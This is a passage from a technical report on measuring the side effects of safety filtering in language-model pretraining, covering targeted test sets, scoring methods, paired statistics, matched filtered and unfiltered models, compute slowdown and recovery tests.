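The sentence "the door opened and the door closed" has seven words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 5/7, or 0.71. Welbl and colleagues used the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 to discard garbled outputs. The average suits that purpose but is a poor measure of style, because random words would score close to 1. It also can't detect when a model tells the same story every time.

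Researchers can measure the diversity of a model's fiction by counting phrases that recur across a hundred stories, but stories in different words could all still end in a reconciliation. Choosing each next token more randomly also raises diversity scores, but it doesn't expand what the model can write about.

Loss on published novels seems like a way around these problems, but it can miss a subject that a model avoids. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a system that checks its own drafts. Suppose that it accepts every draft that passes a classifier, but accepts a draft that fails with only a small probability ε. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token then rises by at most

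−ln(ε) / n

If ε is one in 100 million and the text is a murder scene of 1,000 tokens, the rise in loss is at most 0.018. The system would almost never write such a scene, yet its loss on one would hardly change, because the penalty applies once and is spread over all the tokens. They argue that a model that learned perfectly from filtered text would have the same hidden bias. Real models learn imperfectly, so their loss on the kind of text that was removed does rise, as the table shows. But a small rise in loss on crime novels would not prove that a model would still start writing a crime scene.

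Post-training also makes stories alike, because it rewards the answers that raters prefer and discourages harmful ones. Even a model trained on many crime novels can then produce gentle villains and familiar phrases. Welbl and colleagues' models had no post-training, so the filter must have caused the changes in their loss. With a finished chatbot, the stories alone aren't enough to tell whether the model never learned to write a menacing character or learned to and then stopped.

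Testing the pretrained models would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. If a pretrained model can continue the opening of a dark scene in the right voice, its training text has left that ability intact, and any blandness in the chatbot comes from post-training.

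## Test sets aimed at the suspected loss

The text a filter removed is the best guide to what a model may have lost. Developers already have this text, so they can build a test from its harmless part instead of hoping a general benchmark covers it. O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford have each done parts of this, though mainly to measure the knowledge they wanted to remove.

### Building a test from the removed text

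The developer starts by randomly sampling a fixed number of removed documents from each source, so that the biggest sources don't dominate the sample. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining data, a simple random sample of the removed documents would have contained mostly scientific papers and web pages, and few of the StackExchange posts that they thought were mostly false positives. Their keyword filter and their more careful filter largely agreed on which papers and web pages to remove but disagreed widely on StackExchange posts, so comparing two filters is an easy way to find likely mistakes.

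Next, readers mark the harmless passages in each document. They need their own rules because a filter's rules often count borderline text as dangerous, and borderline text is the most useful for this test. A second language model can do most of the marking if people check a sample of its decisions. Marking passages is better than marking whole documents because, as Rathi and Radford found, much of a flagged document may be harmless.

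The developer then labels each passage by topic, source, dialect and genre. The report on oil prices that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed would count as economics, web text, standard English and news. Labeling dialects requires native speakers.

Part of this text has to stay out of the training data of every model in the comparison. If the unfiltered model was trained on a test passage, it will predict the passage partly from memory, and the filter will seem to have done more damage than it did. Copies cause the same problem, and a news agency's report may appear on dozens of websites. O'Brien and colleagues faced this problem when they trained their classifier, because they had a language model rewrite scientific papers as lectures, articles and exams. They kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data. For models that already exist, the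 developer can no longer hold text out, but can run the same filter on web pages published after the training data ends.

Questions about rare facts should come from the removed text that the unfiltered model trained on, rather than from the held-out part. If only one document contains a fact and the developer holds it out, neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model can learn it, so the test shows no difference between them. The held-out part is suitable for measuring prediction loss and for questions about facts that several documents repeat.

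A language model can write the questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and asked for a multiple-choice question about each. Experts had to be able to answer the question without the abstract, while non-experts had to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The prompt fixed the position of the correct answer and warned against always making it the longest. The same method would work for harmless abstracts. The model being tested should answer the questions both with and without the abstracts. If it does well only with them, it has lost knowledge but can still understand text about the subject. If it does badly both times, the questions may be bad, or the model may not understand the vocabulary.

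The prompt in *GACC-Bench* (2026) tells the question writer to reject a document that can't support a good question instead of switching to an easier question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,854 problems from 84 textbook chapters on machine learning and finance for $515. The system also labels the problems, so a developer can see which parts of a subject a model has lost. But all the problems are multiple-choice, and textbooks contain few of the obscure facts and none of the informal writing that a filter may remove.

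People still need to check the questions. For *SPM-Bench* (2026), a machine-written test on a type of microscopy, four leading models rated the same 200 questions. GPT-5.5 gave them an average of 3.98 out of 5 for scientific accuracy, and Qwen 3.6 Max gave them 4.90, so one model's approval is weak evidence that the questions are accurate. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags questions whose results don't fit the models' overall scores, and up to 84% of the questions it flagged had evident flaws. A developer should run this check only on unfiltered models, because a good question about a removed topic would also look faulty if otherwise strong filtered models kept getting it wrong.

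Finally, the test needs control questions on subjects the filter should not have affected. If a filtered model scores 5 points lower on harmless virology and 4 points lower on medieval history, most of the virology drop is not specific to virology. The controls should resemble the main test in form. Rathi and Radford compared answers to common medical questions with answers to Alpaca, a set of general requests with similar phrasing, from which they had removed the medical ones. The filtered models did almost as well on Alpaca as the unfiltered model, so their bad medical answers came from missing knowledge, not a general inability to answer questions.

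Filtering can also remove practice with a test's format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the extra multiple-choice training that also raised their LAMBADA scores. Both gained about 2 points on the hard-to-guess weapons questions, but the filtered model stayed almost 10 points behind, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap.

### Choosing a score

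Different losses need different scores.

| Score | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | Neighbouring fields, dialects, fiction | Hard to translate into usefulness |
| Multiple choice | Textbook knowledge, telling harmful text from harmless | The options help the model guess |
| Cloze | Facts with short answers | Some questions make no sense without the options |
| Free answers marked by a judge | Rare facts, explanations, stories | The judge makes mistakes, and the model may refuse |
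| Real tasks | Moderation, red-teaming, research help | Expensive, so there are usually few of them |

In cloze scoring, the format described earlier for the weapons test, the model never sees the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted each answer's probability for length, since longer answers would otherwise score lower just for having more tokens. They left out 197 of the 1,273 weapons questions because those questions depended on seeing the options together, for example when one option was "Both A and D".

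In the same study, the choice of score changed which filter looked stronger. Lower scores mean the filter removed more of the targeted knowledge.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Mixed filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |

The mixed filter removed more by the multiple-choice score, and the strong filter removed more by the cloze score. The gaps between the two filters are small enough to be noise, but a developer who used only one score would not have known that the order was uncertain. The two scores disagreed more when O'Brien and colleagues tested other developers' models. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, beat their unfiltered model by 9 points on multiple choice, but both scored about 36% on cloze. Much of Gemma's lead may therefore have come from skill at choosing between options.

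Multiple-choice scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on synthetic papers full of false biology, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover. The model's scores often rose, though false text shouldn't teach it the right answers. They suspect that the papers made the model familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the tests. A developer who adds replacement text to repair a loss could be misled in the same way, because the model might get better at guessing without regaining the lost facts.

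Loss has the opposite problem. It can make two filters look very different when an exam shows no difference. Measured by compute slowdown, a loss-based measure, Rathi and Radford's token removal suppressed medicine far more than document filtering did, but models trained with either method scored around chance on the medical exams. When the models wrote their own answers to medical questions, token filtering cut correctness at least tenfold, while document filtering had a milder effect. Rathi and Radford also warn that loss favours loss masking, which directly stops a model from learning to predict the filtered tokens. However, loss was the only score they could use on their smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the other tests.

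Free-form answers need a judge that scores correctness separately from style. Rathi and Radford asked their models how to tell a cold from Covid. The model trained with document filtering gave a neat numbered list in which a cold typically occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored relevance, coherence and correctness separately, so a reply like this could score well on the first two and still be marked incorrect.

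For dialects, it helps to test expressions in context. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) tested models on figurative expressions in Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco, both alone and in context. The tests with context revealed more significant differences between models.

Tests on real tasks give the closest measure of what users would lose. A developer could have both models moderate the same 300 forum posts, or have biologists use each model to plan harmless experiments. These tests are slow to run and mark, so they are best for checking whether a loss found by a quicker test matters in practice.

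### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose an unfiltered and a filtered model answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 480 and wrong on 320. The unfiltered model alone is right on 120, and the filtered model alone is right on 80, so the unfiltered model scores 60% and the filtered model scores 56%. If the two models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and the 4-point gap would not be statistically significant.

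McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong, since the rest say nothing about which model is better. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is 39² / 200, or 7.6. If the two models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the same 4-point gap is now significant. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the test to compare models and to compare two ways of scoring the same model.

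A developer should work out how many questions they need before writing any. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for right-or-wrong answers, comes to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and δ is the drop to be found. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, z₂ is 0.84. If the models differ on 20% of questions, finding a 2-point drop takes

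7.85 × (0.20 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 questions.

Detecting a 5-point drop takes about 620 questions, and a 10-point drop about 150. Kotawala shows that a natural shortcut for paired data gives half the right number of questions in three of five well-known sample-size tools and formulas. In one example, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

Few harmless topics can supply 3,900 good questions, but a developer can get more information from each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends scoring the probability a model gives to the correct option, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. When a model has to write its answers, asking each question several times also helps. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

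Many questions about the same document give less information than the same number of independent questions, because a model that doesn't know the subject will tend to miss all of them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that the true standard error was three times the estimate that treats questions as independent, so the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

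The same problem arises when a gap between models is concentrated in a few subjects, as one would expect from a filter. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, Kotawala compared two models that were adjacent in a ranking and 6.6 points apart. If the questions were treated as independent, 432 were enough to establish the gap. After allowing for its concentration by subject, the number rose to 13,621, more than the test contains. A developer who suspects a loss in one field should therefore score that field separately. Even then, the formulas leave out the effect of the random seed.

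### Testing many groups at once

If 40 groups were each tested at the 5% significance level, a harmless filter would produce two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the tests were independent. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 tests on MMLU scores across models, subjects and pairs of personas, such as two ethnicities. Five differences were significant, and only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

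That study used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of 40 groups needs a p-value below 0.00125. Kotawala calculates that this requires 2.11 times as many questions.

| Drop to find | Questions for one group | Questions per group with 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 | 8,300 |
| 5 points | 620 | 1,300 |
| 10 points | 150 | 310 |

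Testing 40 groups for 5-point drops would take about 52,000 questions. At 28 cents each, they would cost about $15,000, less than half of what Tice and colleagues paid to train one model. Testing for 2-point drops would take over 300,000 questions, and few removed collections could supply that many without repetition.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, instead of the chance of having any. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k / 40. Every group up to that position counts as a loss. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02 and the rest are larger than 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg flags three groups and Bonferroni only one. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) uses the method for its greater power when comparing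 eight models. It also suits a first search for damage, where missing a real loss is usually worse than checking a false one. The developer can then retest the flagged groups with new questions.

The correction works only if the developer chooses the groups before seeing the results. If they look at 200 possible groups, report the 10 with the largest drops and correct for only 10, the false alarms return. Kotawala therefore defines each family of comparisons before looking at any p-values. The developer should also decide in advance which score to use and how large a drop would matter.

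A fixed list can miss a capability loss that nobody thought of. To look for one, the developer can split the held-out documents in half and find those in the first half on which the filtered model's loss is highest relative to the unfiltered model's. Those documents may have something in common, such as a region, a decade or a type of website. Some of the largest gaps will be noise, so only a group that also shows a gap in the second half should count.

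### Biased judges and secret questions

A test can miss a loss if the same model helps build both the filter and the test. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort the features that defined medical tokens and to label documents for their document classifier. They also used it to clean their medical and non-medical test texts and to judge the models' answers. If Claude classed first-aid advice for hikers as clinical medicine, the filter would remove this advice from the training data and the cleaning step would remove it from the non-medical test text, so the test would miss the loss. Using another company's model for the test reduces this risk, but both models may have learned similar errors from the web. People should read the passages on which the two models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

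Once a test's questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model's score will then be a poor measure of the filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues used three models to look for weapons questions that could be answered without seeing the question. One of them, Llama 3.3, could not have memorised the answers because its training data ended in December 2023 and the test came out in March 2024.

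Some test sets are also too sensitive to publish. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents their filter had removed, and they redacted parts of their prompts. The harmless passages are less of a risk, but they are similar to the dangerous ones, and a reader may have marked some dangerous passages as harmless. A developer can keep the questions private and publish each model's result on every question, along with the question's group label. The Ukrainian grammar study released the raw scores of all 19 models on every pair of sentences, so anyone can recompute its results without running a model. Releasing scores like this for a private test would let outsiders check its statistics but not the quality of its questions, so the developer should also let a few outside experts read them.

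## Comparison with a model trained on unfiltered data

Measuring the capability lost to filtering requires comparing two models that differ only in the safety change to their training data. The filtered model's score alone is not enough, even on a good test set. If it answers 52% of harmless toxicology questions correctly, the filter may have lowered its score by 15 points or not at all.

A similar model from another developer is a poor substitute for an unfiltered version of the same model. On the hard-to-guess weapons questions, O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored about 17 points below Google's Gemma 3 4B. But their unfiltered model also scored 9 points below Gemma, so more than half of the gap was unrelated to the filter. Differences unrelated to filtering could also affect the comparison on a test of harmless knowledge.

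The lack of an unfiltered Evo 2 also limits what researchers can learn from later experiments on that DNA model. Other researchers improved some of its abilities by training it further on viral genomes, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether this restored all of the ability lost to filtering or only a small part.

### What has to be equal

Any other difference between the two models can distort the comparison in either direction.

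| Difference | How it can hide a loss | How it can invent a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Size or architecture | The filtered model is larger and learns more from the text that remains | The filtered model is smaller |
| Number of tokens | The filtered model trains for longer | The developer removes text and doesn't replace it |
| Replacement text | It resembles the test questions | It is poorer or more repetitive than the harmless text that the filter removed |
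| Data order | The filtered model reads the tested subject later, so it forgets less | The filtered model reads the subject earlier |
| Post-training | It teaches the missing subject | It makes only the filtered model refuse |

Giving both models the same number of tokens is sensible but has side effects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. One model was trained on all the articles, a second on everything except biology (3.7% of the tokens), and a third on everything except biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. All three were trained for the same number of steps, and the results are averages of three runs.

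On culture, geography and history, both filtered models had a lower loss than the unfiltered one because they had spent more of their training on those subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model without biology did worse than the unfiltered one, even though it had also trained more on those subjects. The measured difference therefore understates the harm from removing biology. An average over all the harmless subjects would have combined the improvement on some with the decline on others.

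A developer who only wants to know whether the whole safety change made the model worse can compare a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained on filtered data plus the real replacement text. To learn whether it mattered which documents were removed, they need a third model, trained after removing the same number of documents at random and replacing them in the same way. If the filtered model does worse than this third model on toxicology, the difference comes from which documents the filter removed.

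Data order is hard to match because removing a document moves every later document forward, unless the developer puts the replacement in exactly the same place. Loss masking avoids this problem because both models process the same text in the same order. Even then, models trained with different random seeds differ by chance, so measuring a small gap reliably requires several seeds of each model.

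Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, but identical post-training can affect two models differently, as refusal training did in Rathi and Radford's experiment. A developer should therefore compare the two models before and after post-training.

### Comparing the change with a control slice

A filtered model may be slightly worse at everything, so a loss on one slice is informative only next to the change on another. With F for the filtered model's loss and U for the unfiltered model's, the loss specific to the suspect slice is

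specific loss = (F − U on the suspect slice) − (F − U on the control slice)

Suppose the loss on forum posts in a dialect rises from 3.00 to 3.20, while the loss on posts in standard English rises from 2.60 to 2.65. Of the 0.20 rise on the dialect, 0.05 is a general weakening and 0.15 is specific to the dialect. If the loss on standard English had instead fallen to 2.57, as it might with extra training on the remaining text, the dialect-specific rise would be 0.23.

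The control text should differ from the text where a capability loss is suspected only in its subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* applies this to the training data by including ordinary scientific papers in the general text, converted in the same way as the papers on virology and nuclear physics. Otherwise, a model trained without virology papers might also have been unfamiliar with the layout, citations and section headings of papers, which would have explained part of its higher loss on virology.

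Maiwald and colleagues' protein models are a clear case of a specific capability loss, since filtering barely changed their test loss on non-viral proteins. The researchers kept sequences similar to the test proteins out of the training data and tested every model on the same non-viral proteins.

They also showed that the change on the control was small, which is a stronger result than failing to detect a change. They chose a margin of 0.02, about a 2% change in perplexity, and the data ruled out a true change that large in either direction. A developer who wants to show that a filter has little effect on a slice should use this kind of test, because noisy data make it harder to pass.

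### Compute slowdown

A rise of 0.1 in loss can be a minor setback on one slice and a severe one on another, because some kinds of text are much harder to improve on. Compute slowdown puts the rise on a common scale. The developer plots the unfiltered model's loss on the slice against training compute, finds the point where it equals the filtered model's loss, and calculates

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute at which the unfiltered model reaches the same loss

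Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on a slice is 2.52 after a quarter of its training compute, 2.46 after half and 2.40 at the end. If the filtered model finishes at 2.52, its compute slowdown is 4, because the unfiltered model reached that loss with a quarter of the compute. On a slice where each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.12 instead of 0.06, the same 0.12 increase in loss would be a slowdown of only 2.

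Rathi and Radford built their curve from unfiltered models of different sizes, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size, and interpolated between them. (Their printed formula is the other way up, with the unfiltered model's compute on top.)

On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter models had compute slowdowns of over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. When the amount of text grows in step with the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. The model trained with document filtering therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the one trained with token removal about as well as one of 22 million. The smallest model in the main series was larger than that, at 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 is probably less precise than the figure of 30.

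The slowdown on biology would be more useful for judging side effects, but Rathi and Radford show the biology results only in charts and don't report a slowdown.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of the slowdown, so a ratio of 0.99 is a slowdown of about 1.01. Its curve comes from the loss at each step of a single unfiltered run. This takes much less compute, since it needs only saved checkpoints of one model. But a model halfway through its run usually has a higher loss than one trained to finish at that point, because its learning rate is still high. The curve therefore makes the unfiltered model appear to learn more slowly than it does, which understates the slowdown.

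Small differences should be interpreted carefully on either version of the scale. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.06, a chance difference of 0.01 between two seeds looks like a 12% slowdown. If the filtered model does better than the unfiltered model did at any point in its training, as on Shilov and colleagues' history articles, the developer has to guess how the unfiltered model's curve would have continued.

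### The recovery test

A filtered model may do badly on a slice because it never learned the subject or because it isn't used to that kind of text. A recovery test can help distinguish these causes. The developer fine-tunes both models on a small amount of harmless text from the weak slice, then measures the gap between them again on different text. Both models need the extra training because it would also improve the unfiltered model.

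Repeating the test with unrelated text also helps. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on the weapons questions did not improve. Training on the same articles quickly undid a different safeguard, which the researchers had applied to a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics, because that model still had the knowledge the filtered models lacked.

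| Outcome | Likely explanation | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes after unrelated text | The model had the knowledge, and something else kept it from showing | That people who use the original model can reach the knowledge |
| It closes after related text, even for facts that the text doesn't contain | The model mostly lacked the style or vocabulary | That every fact survived, especially the rare ones |
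| It closes only for facts in the text | The model lacked the facts and has now learned some | That it has regained the rest of the subject |
| It stays open | The model probably lacks the knowledge | How much more text would restore it |

Models that never read a topic also recover it more slowly than models that read it and then unlearned it. In one experiment in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, small models were trained on children's stories with some topics left out. After fine-tuning on 128 passages from each missing topic, their compute ratio on those topics rose from 0.78 to 0.87, closing about 40% of the gap to an unfiltered model. For a model that had read everything and then unlearned the topics, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, closing about 90% of the gap. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern on Wikipedia. A model that had unlearned biology caught up with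 the unfiltered model after 13 million tokens of biology, while a model that had never read the biology articles needed 85 million.

But relearning speed is an imperfect guide. Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with one that had unlearned medicine after training. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as the unlearned model. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, because document filtering leaves some medicine in the corpus and the model had less to relearn.

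These experiments tested how easily an attacker could restore dangerous knowledge, not whether filtering had also weakened harmless capabilities. They stopped when the filtered model matched an unfiltered model that had received no extra training, which is an easier target than a fine-tuned unfiltered model.

A model can recover on one measure without recovering on another. Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered model needed at most about half as much compute to recover its ability to predict the effects of mutations as to recover its prediction loss. Full recovery cost no more than about $80, but in their 650-million-parameter models it raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, more than filtering had. A recovery test therefore also needs a control slice, such as non-viral proteins.

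If the gap closes quickly, the developer can repair it with little extra training by including the missing text in post-training. Until then, the loss affects the model's users, whatever its cause.

### Costs and cheaper substitutes

The main obstacle to training matched pairs is the price. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI. That cost them about $35,000 per model, but would cost $80,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Three seeds each of a filtered and an unfiltered model would therefore cost between $210,000 and $480,000. Filtering the data is much cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues' full filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, or about 2,900 GPU-hours.

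Reusing an existing unfiltered model as the baseline saves a training run. Tice and colleagues took theirs from O'Brien and colleagues' project, which used the same pretraining data and model size. However, every later model must then follow the old training recipe, and any quirk of that single baseline run affects every comparison.

The removable sets of neurons described earlier are part of GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method from Anthropic and the software company AE Studio. GRAM produces the versions with and without a subject in one run, so they share a seed, data order and token count, and match better in those respects than two separate runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* compares GRAM with five separate filtered runs and finds similar loss on general text, on the subjects the developer kept and on those they removed.

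A developer could use this to measure a filter's side effects by sending every document that the filter flags, false positives included, into one module. Deleting the module would then show roughly what those documents had taught the model. No one appears to have tried this, and there are reasons to expect an imperfect match:

- In the 800-million-parameter models, the shared part of the network also learned from the specialised text about half of the time. A model without the module may therefore keep knowledge that a truly filtered model would never have had.
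- GRAM does more than a filter when some of the text has no label. With labels on only half of the data, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so GRAM could exaggerate the effect of a filter that misses many documents.
- The match with filtering is in prediction loss only, and it may not hold for answering questions or writing stories.

**Small models.** Under the same square rule, a 61-million-parameter model takes about 900 times less compute than a 1.8-billion-parameter one, so a developer can train many small pairs of filtered and unfiltered models. But small pairs can miss a loss that appears only in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found a significant drop in predicting the effects of viral mutations only in their two largest models, because the smaller unfiltered models were too weak at the task for filtering to reduce their performance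 much. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on that task, but 99% as much on non-viral proteins. Training pairs at several sizes and following the trend is therefore safer than relying on one small pair.

The developer can also train one model through pretraining, copy it, and filter only the midtraining text of one copy. In Tice and colleagues' set-up, midtraining was one eleventh of the tokens, so the second copy's midtraining would take roughly 1,800 H100-hours. But Rathi and Radford found that loss masking was about ten times less effective when it started after 40% of training than when it started at the beginning, so a branch at midtraining would probably understate the capability loss from filtering the whole corpus. Rare facts may be an exception, because models remember best what they read late in training.

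Researchers can also branch in the other direction by training a copy of a filtered model on the removed text. If the copy hardly improves on a harmless slice, filtering probably caused little loss there. This method can show a loss on general text that filtering did not cause. In the children's story experiment, fully fine-tuned copies had a compute ratio of 0.87 on the ordinary topics, compared with 0.96 for filtered models trained from scratch. Part of the difference came from a shorter first stage, since the researchers gave each method the same total compute. In the 800-million-parameter models, such copies performed similarly to separately filtered models.

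### Models that outsiders can test now

O'Brien and colleagues have released the most useful set of models for studying weapons filters. On Hugging Face, the unfiltered model is "deep-ignorance-unfiltered", the strongly filtered one is "deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter", and the mixed one is "deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal". None has had instruction training, so they suit tests of knowledge and prediction loss better than tests of conversation. The pretraining and midtraining text is also public, so anyone can look up how often a fact appears in it.

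Tice and colleagues have released their models, data and tests, which would be suitable for looking for capability losses in computing or science fiction. Maini and colleagues have also released models from their work on rewritten and labelled web text.

Outsiders have so far mostly tested how well the safety measures hold up. For example, O'Brien and colleagues attacked Maini and colleagues' models with harmful fine-tuning and with prompts full of examples of compliance, and found that filtering gave no consistent protection. No outside group appears to have used any of these sets to look for losses in harmless fields, dialects or fiction. Kyle O'Brien co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*, so the reuse of the *Deep Ignorance* baseline in *Alignment Pretraining* is not an independent check.

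### What the existing pairs leave out

The "unfiltered" model is usually trained on data that has already had some quality filtering, so the comparison measures only the added effect of the safety filter. Rathi and Radford trained theirs on the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did badly on the relevant tests when trained on ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues used DCLM, which its creators had already cleaned and filtered for quality.

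Quality filtering may do more harm as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on raw web text with models trained on quality-filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions even after 100 billion tokens. In larger models, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. The right baseline for a very large model might therefore be one trained on raw web text, which no published pair includes.

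Most of the larger pairs also have only one run per model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports three seeds for models below 2 billion parameters but only one for those of 2 and 5 billion. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on the virology it was meant to keep was well above the trend from the smaller models. The researchers attributed this to their training settings and marked on the chart where they think the true value lies.

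These results may not hold for the largest models. Filters suppress their target more strongly as models grow, but Rathi and Radford's larger models also recovered more of the harmless knowledge from the remaining text, so the damage to harmless knowledge could grow or shrink with scale. No frontier laboratory appears to have released a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a medium-sized pair and don't mention releasing it. A laboratory could keep both models private and still publish each one's loss on every slice, along with the unfiltered model's loss curve. Outsiders need only those figures to calculate the slowdown.
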